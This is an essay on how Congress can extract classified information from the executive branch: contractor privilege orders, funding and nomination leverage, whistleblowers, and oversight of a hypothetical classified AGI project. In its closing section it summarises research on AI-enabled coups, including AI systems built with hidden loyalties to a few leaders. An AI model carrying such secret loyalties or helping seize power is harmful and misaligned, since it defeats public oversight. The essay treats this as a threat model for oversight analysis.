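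Just Security wrote that courts generally defer to OLC opinions, though they are not bound to. Executive Functions saw no basis for deference on this question, and it has the better argument because OLC was defining the powers of its own client, the executive branch, against Congress.

Ten Democratic senators objected on different grounds in an August 26 letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They argued that the privilege exists to protect candid advice that government subordinates give the President. Private advisers take no oath and are exempt from federal ethics and record-keeping laws, so the senators feared that these advisers could shape policy without answering to anyone. They asked for a list of every outside adviser the White House considered privileged, along with records about the opinion, by September 4.

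The senators' claim that OLC's position contradicted settled case law is weaker. The rulings they quoted reject an *absolute* privilege for presidential communications, and OLC had not claimed one for advisers' conversations. No court has settled whether the qualified privilege reaches private citizens. The senators' point about accountability is stronger. Outsiders have few formal ties to the government, which OLC treats as a reason they need more secrecy and the senators treat as a reason for more scrutiny.

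Just Security's distinction between advising and lobbying may help decide which communications with companies to protect, but it will be hard to apply. When a President asks the head of a chip company about export rules, the answer may be both expert advice and a request for better business conditions. A court that wanted to protect the advice without hiding the lobbying might have to read the messages privately.

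The opinion covers few of the records that a committee would want from a contractor on a classified program. Test results and emails between engineers and a program office seldom involve the President or his direct advisers. Trump's order of November 20 covers a much wider range of material.

### The November 2026 order on contractors

Executive Order 14438 applies to every federal contractor and subcontractor, which means tens of thousands of businesses, according to ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). It is not limited to classified work. Inquisitr's *Trump orders contractors to notify White House before responding to Congress* (2026) gives a detailed account of what these businesses have to do:

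- **Report.** They must immediately tell the White House and the contracting agency about any congressional request concerning their work or communications with the executive branch, including requests already pending.
- **Coordinate.** They must work out their response with both offices.
- **Withhold.** They must obey instructions to keep back communications that either office has deemed privileged.

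Contractors are also responsible for their subcontractors. If a company disobeys, the agency must consider terminating its contracts, suspending it, or debarring it, which means excluding it from future government contracts. Higham (2026) noted in *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* that the penalties are not automatic. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the agencies for the White House, has to write guidance on how this will work.

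Trump defended the order as a response to congressional leaders who were "harassing private companies that contract with the Federal Government." In the order, he also asserted that Congress may not receive privileged information, including exchanges between federal employees and contractors, until the executive branch has had a chance to claim privilege. This extends the practice Jonathan Shaub called prophylactic privilege to companies.

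The duty to report is the easiest part to defend. The government has a legitimate interest in knowing that a contractor is about to give someone a classified document, and a warning gives it time to negotiate or sue. But the order sets no deadline for the executive branch to decide. According to Sidley's *A Rock and a Hard Place* (2026), the order also leaves open which of a contractor's communications could be privileged and what a company should do when Congress and the administration make conflicting demands.

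The duty to withhold has a more basic defect because the order lets an agency decide that a communication is privileged. Under the July 2026 ruling in Peter Navarro's case, only the President or someone he has designated can invoke executive privilege. Government lawyers might argue that Trump designated the agencies by signing the order. The court left that possibility open, but it fits badly with Ronald Reagan's 1982 memorandum. Until a court accepts the argument, an agency's instruction to withhold is a poor defense to contempt.

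### Whether Trump had the authority

The White House's *Protecting the Executive’s Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026) cites the Constitution and the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act, a 1949 procurement law that lets the President set policies for an "economical and efficient" purchasing system. That wording probably explains "efficiencies" in the title. It may also explain why Trump argued in the order that taxpayers lose money when contractors and the government pursue separate legal strategies over the same congressional request.

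Courts have sometimes accepted a fairly loose connection to efficiency. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the appeals court in Washington let Jimmy Carter require contractors to follow wage and price guidelines, since lower prices could save the government money. But in 1996 the same court struck down Bill Clinton's order against hiring contractors that permanently replaced striking workers, because it conflicted with federal labor law.

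Judges have become more skeptical since then. According to Jenner & Block's *Newest Executive Order Taking Aim at DEI in Federal Contracting*, courts blocked both the vaccine requirement and the $15 minimum wage for contractors. *Navigating a New Judicial Landscape*, a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, describes executive orders like these as a way for Presidents to make policy they probably could not have gotten through Congress.

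The 1996 decision may be the most useful to someone challenging Trump's order. The contempt statute makes it a crime for a witness to defy a congressional subpoena, and a President should not be able to use a purchasing law to require what another law punishes. The government would answer that a witness commits no crime by withholding material that a valid privilege protects. That is true, but the order would then depend on the strength of the privilege claim in each case. The argument that the order saves money is weaker, because waiting for the White House and an agency to review every response could easily cost more than it saves.

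Trump could fall back on his constitutional power to protect secrets. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* says that relying on the Constitution instead of the procurement law is more likely to raise separation-of-powers questions. It adds that Congress can narrow the procurement law or legislate against a particular requirement, as it did when it tried to prevent an order making contractors disclose their political spending. Trump could veto a similar bill about this order.

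A company might also object to being debarred as punishment. The Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors* explains that procurement rules let agencies debar contractors for certain misconduct, including some that officials find without a conviction or court judgment. But the rules have long allowed debarment only to protect the government, not to punish contractors. A contractor that obeyed a lawful subpoena could argue that it had shown no dishonesty or incompetence.

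A contractor could also invoke the First Amendment. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that the government generally cannot end a contractor's work in retaliation for protected speech, and in 2014 that a public employee's truthful testimony under subpoena can be protected speech. Together the rulings give a contractor a decent claim when the testimony is unclassified, but they would help much less if the company had disclosed a military secret.

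These protections have a practical limit. An agency can end most federal contracts "for convenience," without accusing the company of anything, as long as it pays for the work already done. It does not have to pay the profits expected from the rest. The agency can also let a contract expire and choose another company next time. A company would find such retaliation very hard to prove.

### A contractor caught between the branches

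Suppose a company builds a classified system for the Defense Department, which provides most of its revenue. In January 2027 a House committee asks for the system's test reports and the company's emails with the program office. The company reports the request, as the order requires, and the department tells it to withhold the emails as privileged. In February the committee subpoenas them.

If the company hands over the emails, the department could start terminating its contracts within weeks. If it refuses, the House could hold it in contempt, but Trump's Justice Department would be unlikely to prosecute a company for following Trump's order. A new administration, however, could still prosecute a February 2027 refusal in early 2032. The company's sincere belief that the emails were privileged would be no defense, as Just Security warned before Trump issued the order.

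The law professor Tillipman (2026), in *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority*, described contractors' choice as one between "an existential risk to their business today and contempt proceedings tomorrow." Most executives would worry more about the immediate risk to their business, and a presidential pardon could remove the risk of contempt. The order may therefore work even if a court would eventually strike it down.

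The company's most useful step would be to ask the White House, in writing, whether the President has personally asserted privilege over these emails. If he has, the company has a real legal argument and can tell the committee whose decision it is following. It could also cite OLC's 1984 opinion against prosecuting officials who withhold information because the President has asserted privilege, and argue that it was acting as the government's agent, as Gerald Ford had said of AT&T. If the President hasn't asserted privilege, the company is relying only on an agency's instruction, and its refusal is much harder to defend.

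The company should also give the committee whatever the instruction does not cover. The test reports, for example, may be classified but not among the communications that the department deemed privileged, so they would need separate arrangements for secure delivery. Committee staff may ask for a list of the withheld emails and the reason for withholding each one. The company has good reason to insist on a subpoena before producing anything sensitive, because if it answers a voluntary request, it cannot later tell the department that it was legally required to comply.

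A company ordinarily cannot ask a court to cancel the subpoena, because the Speech or Debate Clause protects the committee from being sued. The clause does not protect the executive branch, so the company could sue to block an executive branch order to withhold the information, or a penalty under that order. A judge might then have to decide whether the privilege claim was valid. The government could also sue the company first, as it did with AT&T. Few contractors would want to sue their largest customer, so a trade association might be a more willing plaintiff.

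The Senate's 1978 enforcement statute exempts executive officials but not private companies, which gives Congress an advantage against contractors that it lacks against agencies. In March 2016, the Senate used the statute to sue the chief executive of Backpage, a classified-ads website, and a judge ordered him to comply with its subpoena that August. No President was claiming privilege in that case, and the Justice Department would probably intervene in a case about a secret program. Even so, a Senate subpoena to a contractor looks like a faster route to a judge than a House subpoena to an agency, and Democrats will control the Senate from January.

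### The first tests

Government lawyers have already tried to protect a private adviser's communications in a civil lawsuit. The American Bar Association sued over the administration's treatment of major law firms and subpoenaed Boris Epshteyn, Trump's personal lawyer and adviser. The Justice Department asked the court to throw out the subpoenas, partly citing presidential communications privilege. But it would not confirm or deny that Trump had received advice from Epshteyn or any other outsider, as Executive Functions reported. It is hard to see how a judge could apply OLC's conditions to conversations that the government will not admit took place. Executive Functions expected the Supreme Court to rule on the issue through an emergency order, perhaps in this case. A ruling for the government would encourage companies to raise the privilege before Congress, although a private plaintiff's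 need for evidence differs from a committee's.

The contractor order is newer, and when Trump issued it, nobody had publicly identified a company with a pending request that it covered. Sidley has advised contractors to look for such requests, preserve their records, and carefully examine any instruction to withhold information that Congress has subpoenaed.

In an early test before Congress, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave an interview to House committees. The White House said it had not directed him to assert executive privilege. Without the President's authority, Huang had no privilege to assert, however confidential his conversations with the White House had been. Other executives who hope to use OLC's opinion will need the White House to claim privilege for them, and it may not want to take responsibility every time a company refuses to answer.

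## What can Congress do without a court order?

Apart from its disused power to arrest witnesses, Congress has four ways to pursue classified information without a court order. It can withhold money or confirmations, publish secrets it already has, protect government employees who come forward, and pass laws that require disclosure. Withholding money or confirmations is probably the most useful, because it denies the President something he wants. But the resulting deals often let members see the material without receiving a copy.

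### Withholding money

The Constitution bars the executive branch from spending money that Congress has not appropriated, and Congress can attach conditions to the money it provides. A typical condition lets an office spend only part of its budget until a committee receives certain documents. The President can refuse to hand them over, but claiming executive privilege does not make the rest of the money available. An official who spends it anyway may be committing a crime, although the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute.

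In December 2025, Congress limited travel spending by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office, mainly to press for video of military strikes on boats. Since September, the US military had been attacking boats off Latin America that it said were carrying drugs. On September 2, it struck one boat a second time, killing two survivors of the first strike. The annual defense policy bill, which Trump signed on December 18, let Hegseth's office spend "not more than 75 percent" of its travel money until it met several demands, according to The Hill's *Frustrated lawmakers hit Hegseth with ultimatum over boat strike videos*. The main demand was to give the House and Senate Armed Services Committees "unedited video of strikes," Washington Examiner's *NDAA requires Hegseth to submit ‘unedited video’ of boat strikes* reported.

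The military showed the committees the September 2 footage in early December. On December 16, Hegseth said that committee members could review it that week but that he would not release it to the public (PBS News, *Hegseth says he won't publicly release video of boat strike*). Admiral Mitch Bradley, who had overseen the strike, briefed the committees the next day. Three Democrats said he told them that the Pentagon could release parts of the video without revealing secrets (ABC News, *Adm. Bradley tells lawmakers it's possible to release part of video*, 2025). Senate Republicans blocked Senator Adam Schiff's attempt to force the video's release to the public and the rest of Congress (Fox News, *Hegseth says Pentagon will not release full, unedited video*).

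The videos of the other strikes apparently had not arrived six months later. The Senate Armed Services Committee demanded them again in a new defense bill it approved in June 2026, according to Federal Times' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (2026). By then the military had disclosed 64 strikes, which had killed at least 191 people. The bill would let Hegseth's office spend only 25 percent of its travel money until the committee received the videos and other material, including an investigation of a US missile strike on an Iranian girls' school. The House committee's version had no such limit, The Washington Times (2026) noted. Representative Bill Keating, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed *Amendment to H.R. 8800*, which would have made the Pentagon publish an unclassified version of the September 2 video.

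The 2025 condition was too mild to accomplish much. An office that spends at a steady rate takes nine months to use up 75 percent of its annual budget. The fiscal year began in October, so Hegseth's staff might not have had to cancel a trip before July. A 25 percent limit would begin to restrict travel by January.

Cutting off money for the boat strikes would have put far more pressure on Hegseth, but many of the lawmakers who wanted the videos did not want to stop the strikes. The Senate committee's Republican chair, Roger Wicker, had concluded that there was "no evidence of war crimes" in the September 2 attack. Congress often has this problem when it uses its power over money, because it can make a penalty severe only by threatening something that at least some of its own members value.

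A President can veto a funding bill, but a veto does not give him the money. But in a long standoff, agencies that have nothing to do with the secret may have to close. A President can also object to the condition. When Trump signed the defense bill, he said in the White House's *Statement by the President* (2025) that he would treat two other funding restrictions consistently with his "exclusive constitutional authorities as Commander in Chief." That wording left him room to spend the money regardless, though he did not say he would.

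### Holding up nominations

The Senate can block a nomination by itself, and the President cannot veto its decision. In early 2013 Barack Obama nominated John Brennan to head the CIA. Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee had long wanted to read secret opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) on killing US citizens abroad who had joined terrorist groups. Obama let the committee see some of them on the day of Brennan's hearing in February. In March the administration agreed to show it the remaining opinions about killing Americans, and the committee approved Brennan the same day.

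Using Brennan's nomination as leverage got results in weeks, on a subject that was classified and close to the President. It helped that Obama wanted Brennan in particular, and that the documents were legal opinions rather than operational plans. The Senate loses this leverage once it confirms the nominee, so it needs the documents by then.

The main weakness of holding up nominees is that a President can fill many posts with acting officials. A federal statute generally limits acting service to 210 days but allows more time while a nomination is pending. In 2026, Trump put Bill Pulte in charge of the intelligence agencies as acting director without waiting for the Senate. Democrats will be able to hold up nominees from January, but this will matter less if Trump is content with acting officials.

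### Publishing secrets that Congress already has

Members of Congress can make a secret public without going to prison if they do so as part of their legislative work. The Speech or Debate Clause provides that "for any Speech or Debate in either ..." Its main purpose is to protect the legislature from intrusion by the executive branch and the courts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the Speech or Debate Clause* (2017).

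Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska tested this protection with the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the Vietnam War. In June 1971 the government was in court trying to stop newspapers from publishing them. On the night of June 29, Gravel called a meeting of the public buildings subcommittee he chaired and read aloud from a copy until he broke down in tears. He then put the rest in the subcommittee's record. He later arranged for Beacon Press, a Boston publisher, to print them as a book.

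A grand jury investigating the leak subpoenaed Leonard Rodberg, an aide who had helped Gravel. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that the grand jury could not question Gravel or Rodberg about what they had done at the meeting. The Court reasoned that an aide shares a member's protection for work that would be a legislative act if the member did it. But it held, five to four, that the clause did not cover the arrangement with Beacon Press, because private publication was not an essential part of the Senate's deliberations. The grand jury could also ask how the papers had reached Gravel, so long as its questions did not involve his legislative acts.

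The Speech or Debate Clause protects a senator who reads a secret document aloud in a hearing, but the senator may be taking a legal risk by giving the same pages to a publisher. The clause does not protect the person who supplied the document. The government never prosecuted Senator Mike Gravel.

### The chambers' release procedures

Gravel acted alone, but each chamber also has a formal procedure for releasing secrets. The House rule works as follows:

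1. The intelligence committee votes that releasing classified information would serve the public interest, and notifies the President.
2. The President has five days to object. He must do so personally and in writing, give his reasons, and certify that the danger to the country outweighs the public interest.
3. If he objects, the committee can refer the matter to the full House, which considers it in a closed session and decides.

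The Senate's procedure, adopted in 1976, is similar, except that the committee must consult the Senate's party leaders before notifying the President of its vote. The procedures are well designed in one respect, because the President must take personal responsibility for secrecy. An agency's lawyer cannot stop the release by saying the President might object later.

On January 29, 2018, the House committee used its procedure, apparently for the first time. Republicans voted to release a four-page memorandum written by the staff of their chairman, Devin Nunes. It accused the FBI of misleading a court to get permission to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The Justice Department had warned that releasing the memorandum without letting the department review it would be "extraordinarily reckless," and the FBI said that it left out important facts. But Trump wanted it published.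 He declassified it on February 2, and the committee released it that day.

On February 5 the committee voted unanimously to release a reply written by its Democrats, but this time Trump declined to declassify the document, citing sensitive passages. The committee's majority could have referred the dispute to the full House but did not, and a redacted version came out on February 24. In the Nunes episode, then, Congress overrode the objections of agencies with the President's help. Neither chamber appears to have voted under these rules to override the President himself, and the episode offers little evidence of what would happen if one did.

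A closer example came before the Senate adopted its rule. In 1975 Gerald Ford asked a Senate committee under Frank Church not to publish its report on CIA plots to kill foreign leaders. The committee presented the report to the full Senate in a closed session on November 20 and released it the same day without a Senate vote. Two months later, however, the House voted to suppress the Pike Committee's report.

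Congress can publish only what it has. Publication works best when members have received a document on condition of secrecy and then decide that the public should know what it says. A President who expects this will provide less next time, as Ford did when he cut off the Pike Committee. Each chamber can also punish its members for bypassing the procedures, up to expulsion. And Congress itself would want to keep many secrets, such as how to build a weapon.

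### Threats to prosecute members who investigate

In November 2026 two administration lawyers suggested that members of Congress could be committing crimes by investigating. The first, White House Counsel Will Scharf, warned in a November 9 letter to Representative Robert Garcia that some of the Democrats' planned tactics "may cross the line into blatant criminality," according to CBS News' *Top White House lawyer warns of "blatant criminality" in Democrats' investigations push* (2026). Scharf quoted Democrats who wanted to hand out subpoenas "like candy" or make a cabinet official "squirm," and argued that they intended to harass people rather than write laws. *White House Counsel Shreds Robert Garcia's 'Lawyer Up' Campaign as 'Blatant Criminality'* (Barth, 2026) quotes the letter at length.

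Two days later Aaron Reitz, the US attorney for southern Texas, began sending letters telling Democrats to preserve their records, including Garcia and Senators Richard Blumenthal, Elizabeth Warren, Elissa Slotkin and Adam Schiff. His letter to Warren cited two criminal civil rights statutes, one against conspiracies to deprive people of their constitutional rights and one against officials who willfully do so (Trapnell and Silverman, 2026, *U.S. attorney warns Elizabeth Warren over probes of Trump allies*). Reitz's theory was that Warren might use her committee to punish people for their association with Trump, which the First Amendment protects. Warren had said on television that "anyone who has been cheating" should expect an investigation.

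Blumenthal (2026) replied the day he received his letter. He called the implied threat baseless, cited the Speech or Debate Clause, and told Reitz to preserve his own communications with the White House. He also pointed out that in February a grand jury had declined to indict Democrats who had told service members to disobey illegal orders.

The law professor Steve Vladeck (2026) gave the fullest legal reply in *264. Congressional Oversight Isn’t a Crime*, arguing that both lawyers had described Congress's power to investigate as far narrower than the Supreme Court ever has. He agreed that the power has limits, but wrote that they "have always been enforced through *civil* fights over subpoenas." He thought the Speech or Debate Clause would almost certainly defeat any prosecution of a member for conducting oversight. He also pointed out that the Democrats had not yet done anything.

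Vladeck is right about the main point, and *Watkins v. United States* (1957), which Scharf quoted, supports him. A labor organizer had refused to tell a House committee about people he had known in the Communist movement, and the Supreme Court threw out his contempt conviction because the committee had not properly explained why its questions were relevant. Nobody suggested prosecuting the committee. I would qualify "civil," since Watkins was a criminal defendant, but the limit protected him as a witness and did not expose any member of Congress to punishment.

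The Speech or Debate Clause protects subpoenas, hearings and votes, but the Supreme Court held in 1979 that it does not cover press releases and newsletters. A prosecutor could try to exploit that limit, and Reitz asked Blumenthal and Slotkin about their public statements. Even where the clause does not apply, the First Amendment protects a politician who promises an investigation, however crudely.

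Reitz confirmed on November 16 that he was conducting a preliminary inquiry, and he faces an ethics complaint over the letters (Rivas, 2026, *Trump prosecutor confirms probe into Democrats’ plans to investigate administration*). Attorney General Todd Blanche said that members of Garcia's committee should be "very worried," but by November 12 he was retreating from the threats (Bardella, 2026, *THE REPORT*). The letters are unlikely to stop experienced senators, but they may have more effect on committee staff, who would have to hire lawyers, and on witnesses already nervous about cooperating.

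### Employees who go to Congress

Federal employees can tell Congress about documents that a committee would not know to request. Congress first protected them by statute in 1912, after Theodore Roosevelt and William Howard Taft had ordered employees not to approach Congress except through their department heads. Under the law, employees' right to give information to Congress "may not be interfered with or denied," but the law gives them no way to enforce it.

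Later laws added remedies. The main ones depend on where a person works:

- **Most civilian employees.** The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 forbids managers to punish employees for reporting lawbreaking, gross waste, abuse of authority or serious dangers to the public. An amendment covers some classified disclosures to Congress, but only if an agency outside the intelligence community classified the information and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods.
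- **Intelligence employees.** The 1989 act excludes the intelligence agencies. Their employees can use the "urgent concern" procedure, which Congress created in 1998 and which broke down in different ways in 2019 and 2026. A 2014 law forbids reprisals against them but leaves enforcement to the executive branch.
- **Soldiers and defense contractors' employees.** Separate statutes protect them when they report wrongdoing to members of Congress, but do not authorize them to disclose classified information unlawfully.

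The executive branch has never accepted that Congress can let employees decide for themselves to share classified information. Congress wrote in the 1998 law that it has a "need to know" about wrongdoing in the executive branch, including the intelligence agencies. When Bill Clinton signed the law, he said it did not limit his constitutional power to control classified disclosures to Congress. The procedure the two branches agreed on sends complaints through executive branch officials first.

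An insider who informs Congress can achieve a lot but may suffer for it, as did Richard Nuccio, the State Department official whose case led to OLC's 1996 memorandum. In 1995 he told Representative Robert Torricelli about alleged links between a Guatemalan colonel on the CIA's payroll and the killings of an American innkeeper and a rebel commander married to an American lawyer. Torricelli made the allegations public. That September the CIA's director dismissed two senior officers, partly because the agency had not kept Congress properly informed. In December 1996 the CIA took away Nuccio's access to its secrets, and he soon left the State Department.

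Losing a clearance can end a career in national security, and courts rarely review the decision, largely because of *Egan*. Congress has banned retaliatory clearance decisions, but an employee who alleges retaliation has to appeal to the agency and then to a panel of inspectors general. A careful employee of a secret program would therefore start with unclassified facts, such as the existence of a safety complaint, and let the committee request the classified details. The committee learns less at first, but the agency has much less reason to accuse the employee of a crime.

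### Laws that require disclosure

Congress can also pass a statute requiring the executive branch to hand over information. Under Justice Jackson's framework, a statute gives Congress a stronger legal position than a committee subpoena does, even on military secrets.

Presidents usually avoid a direct test by signing the law and reserving a right to disregard parts of it. In a December 2025 White House statement, Trump listed 25 sections of the defense bill that "purport to require" him to give Congress privileged information. He said he would treat them consistently with his "constitutional authority to withhold information." One section requires reports on sensitive programs that fail or become compromised, which a committee overseeing a secret technology would want.

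A signing statement that objects to a reporting requirement gives officials a reason to leave things out, and Congress may not be able to tell what is missing. The statement does not change the law or prove that an agency will withhold anything, and some reports probably arrive on time despite the objection.

Joe Biden made a similar reservation in March 2023, when he signed a law requiring the intelligence agencies to declassify what they knew about possible links between a laboratory in Wuhan, China, and the origin of COVID-19. The House had passed it 419 to 0 and the Senate without objection. The agencies published a summary of about ten pages that June, a few days late. Supporters of the law complained, with some justification, that it required the agencies to release the underlying information, since the text said "any and all."

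If the President ignored a statute, Congress would still have to sue or withhold money to enforce it. The foreign aid laws of 1959 to 1961 suggest a better design. They required either the documents or a certification from the President, so even if Congress did not get the secret, it would find out who was withholding it and why.

### The dispute over presidential records

On April 1, 2026, OLC declared an entire disclosure-related statute, the Presidential Records Act of 1978, unconstitutional, rather than objecting only to particular provisions. The act makes White House records public property, requires Presidents to preserve them, and gives the National Archives custody when a President leaves office. OLC concluded that Congress had no power to pass the act and that "the President need not further comply with its dictates."

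OLC argued that Presidents had owned their papers until the 1970s and that Congress had no valid legislative need for the 1978 act. It also argued that Congress cannot use its spending power to "regulate coordinate branches of government." The main obstacle to OLC's position was the Supreme Court's 1977 decision upholding the law that gave the government custody of Richard Nixon's tapes and papers. OLC said that law was much narrower than the 1978 act and that the decision was wrong in any case.

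The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026) gave several answers to OLC. In 1977, the Supreme Court found "abundant" precedent for regulating executive branch documents and concluded that Congress had a similar power over presidential ones. OLC failed to address the constitutional clause that lets Congress make rules for federal property. The act gives Congress no access to a sitting President's records. After he leaves office, a committee can request them, but both he and his successor can still claim privilege. If the provision allowing these requests were invalid, the act directs courts to leave the rest in force.

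These answers are mostly persuasive, and the last one especially weakens OLC's conclusion that the whole act is invalid. The property argument is weaker. White House records are federal property because the 1978 act made them so, and an appeals court held that Nixon owned his papers before Congress took them. The government eventually paid his estate $18 million. OLC could reply that Congress cannot create its own authority by declaring the papers public, but that would not overcome the 1977 decision.

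In May, Judge John Bates, who had ruled for the House in the Miers case, issued an injunction against the administration in the dispute over the act. A trial judge's order does not bind other courts, and OLC seems to have written its attack on the 1977 decision mainly for the Supreme Court.

In practice, Congress needs the records to survive a change of President. The House committee investigating January 6 got Trump's White House records in 2022 because the National Archives had them and Biden agreed to release them. If a President can destroy his records or take them home, his successor may have nothing to release. OLC's argument does not cover most agency records, because they fall under a separate 1950 law and OLC distinguished Congress's power over agencies from its power over the President's office. The records of a program run by a department would therefore be more secure than those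 of one run from the White House.

### Bills to speed up subpoena suits

Congress could also pass a law to speed up its lawsuits, and both parties have tried. In 2017 the Republican-controlled House passed a bill by Representative Darrell Issa of California that would have let Congress sue over defied subpoenas and required courts to expedite the cases. The Democratic version, part of the Protecting Our Democracy Act, passed the House in December 2021 by 220 votes to 208. The Senate did not vote on either bill.

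The 2021 bill would have given both chambers and their committees an explicit right to sue, which would have settled the question left open in Don McGahn's case. A committee could have asked for a panel of three judges, with an appeal straight to the Supreme Court. Courts could also have fined agency heads personally, and the government could not have paid the fines for them.

The direct appeal would probably save the most time, because appeals caused most of the delay in McGahn's case. But reaching the Supreme Court faster would be risky for Congress, since the justices might recognize a stronger privilege than the appeals court did in *AT&T*.

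Trump would probably veto such a bill if it passed on its own. Democrats could attach it to the annual defense bill, which Presidents are reluctant to veto, but they would need Republican votes to override him if he did. Some Republicans may be more interested in a version that takes effect in January 2029, because neither party can be sure whose President it would constrain.

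## Could Congress force disclosure about a classified AGI project?

If Congress knew that a classified AGI project existed, it could probably find out what the project costs, whether it has had serious accidents and who may give the system orders. It would have much more trouble getting the advice the President received, and would almost certainly never get a copy of the system. Congress would probably learn more by bargaining over funding than by suing, because by the time a court enforced a subpoena, the project would have replaced the system that the documents describe.

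### What exists in December 2026

No US government project to build AGI is publicly known, but the military is known to do classified work with the leading AI companies. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for prototype tools for uses from logistics to "warfighting." According to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), these prototypes became the basis of AI tools that now run on the department's classified networks. Biddle's news site, The Intercept, had to sue to get the contract documents, and many of the roughly 400 pages were heavily redacted. The contracts pay for military tools based on the companies' technology, not for a government program to build AGI.

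Government lawyers have had trouble saying what one of these contracts requires. A document in the set asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates," one that would seldom turn down a military request. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer confirmed this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording. That may well be true, although The Intercept had asked only for final contracts and none of the papers was marked as a draft.

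The Pentagon's AI office has also become harder to follow. In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence," and the office became the Super Intelligence Office. The new name does not mean that it has built anything more advanced. Its website now lists only two officials, and spokespeople would not say who runs the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for command and intelligence, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. (The new vocabulary is a small trap for committees. A subpoena for records about "artificial intelligence" should say that it covers "super intelligence" too.)

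The White House also has a voluntary accord with six AI companies, which promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The administration was considering whether to make the promises binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Congress cannot enforce voluntary promises, but it can subpoena the resulting audit reports.

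### Proposals for a national project

The best-known proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024, its top recommendation called on Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, the government technology site MeriTalk reported. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners, described broad interest in both parties in outcompeting China.

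Chessen and Martell (2025) replied in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that the Manhattan Project was too narrow a model and that the Apollo program, which drew on the whole of society, was a better one. The choice would greatly affect oversight, because NASA ran Apollo largely in public, while officials hid the Manhattan Project's purpose from nearly everyone in Congress, which funded it.

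Under the commission's plan, Congress would create the project by law. That would be its best opportunity to secure access, because it could write the reporting rules before funding the project. Congress would not have that opportunity if a President quietly started a project with existing funds.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, examines how a few people could seize power if they controlled AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, build in secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or keep the most dangerous capabilities for a small group. The most likely plotters would be heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. The paper recommends more government oversight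 of these projects, audits for secret loyalties and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers.

The coup scenario is speculative, but it shows a weakness in the law. Executive privilege relies on the President to judge how much secrecy the public interest requires, even when the President or his subordinates might be the danger.

### Finding out that a project exists

A committee cannot subpoena the records of a project it has never heard of. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was leading an investigation of military spending, asked about an enormous plant in Washington State. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told him it was part of a secret project, and Truman agreed to stop asking. He got a full briefing on the atomic bomb in April 1945, after becoming President.

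Congress has better protection now. The Defense Department must report its special access programs to the armed services and appropriations committees every year, and must notify them before it starts a new one. But the Secretary can limit the most sensitive details to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. A few members might therefore know the details of an AGI project that the committee investigating AI had never heard of. A department might also treat the project as an expansion of a program it had already reported, rather than a new one. And these Defense Department reporting rules would not cover a project run from the White House.

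An investigator without a tip would have to work from unclassified traces. Training a very advanced system takes many chips and a lot of electricity, which someone has to buy. A committee could ask each department, and the companies already known to work with the Pentagon, for a list of every federal agreement to train or deploy advanced AI, giving only the dates, the amounts and the office in charge. The list would contain no technical secrets, so a refusal would be hard to justify and would suggest where to look.

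It would also help to ask officials, under oath and in closed session, whether such a project exists. An official can decline to answer, but lying to Congress is a crime that no privilege excuses, and a jury convicted Rita Lavelle of it. An employee of the project might also come forward, and just confirming that it exists would be enough to start an inquiry.

Congress can restrict a project it doesn't know about. It could forbid agencies to spend money on training any AI system above a stated size unless they had notified named committees. An official who funded such training without notifying them would be spending the money unlawfully. The Justice Department might never prosecute, but budget officers and contractors would have their own reason to ask whether the committees had been notified.

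### If a department ran the project

Suppose Congress learns in 2027 of an AGI project inside the Defense Department. A committee would subpoena the project's director for testimony and the Secretary, who controls the department's records, for documents. The administration would invoke executive privilege, citing national security to withhold technical material and deliberative process to withhold internal memos. Neither official could make either claim without the President's authority, and neither works closely enough with the President to claim immunity as a presidential adviser.

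A director who refuses on his own has a weak legal position. Under the July 2026 ruling against Peter Navarro, he has no privilege to invoke, and sincerely believing that classification excuses him is not a defense. The Justice Department's 1984 opinion against prosecution does not protect him because nobody has authorized his refusal. For the same reason, the Senate might be able to sue him under its 1978 enforcement statute.

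The committee's quickest step would be to write to the President and ask whether he ordered the refusal. If he did not, he can replace the director or tell him to answer. Asking matters for an AGI project because, according to Forethought, the head of the project is one of the people who might misuse it, so a director who hides test results from Congress may also be hiding them from the President.

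If the President did order the refusal, Congress could not rely on most of these options. The Senate's statute would not apply, the House's right to sue is unsettled, and any prosecution would have to wait for a later administration.

Congress's remaining leverage is funding, and an AGI project would be unusually vulnerable to funding delays. A President who thinks he is in a race cannot easily wait while Congress releases a quarter of the budget at a time. But many members of Congress would think they were in the same race, and would see a condition that delayed training by three months as helping China. The committee would therefore do better to hold back money for the next expansion than for work already under way.

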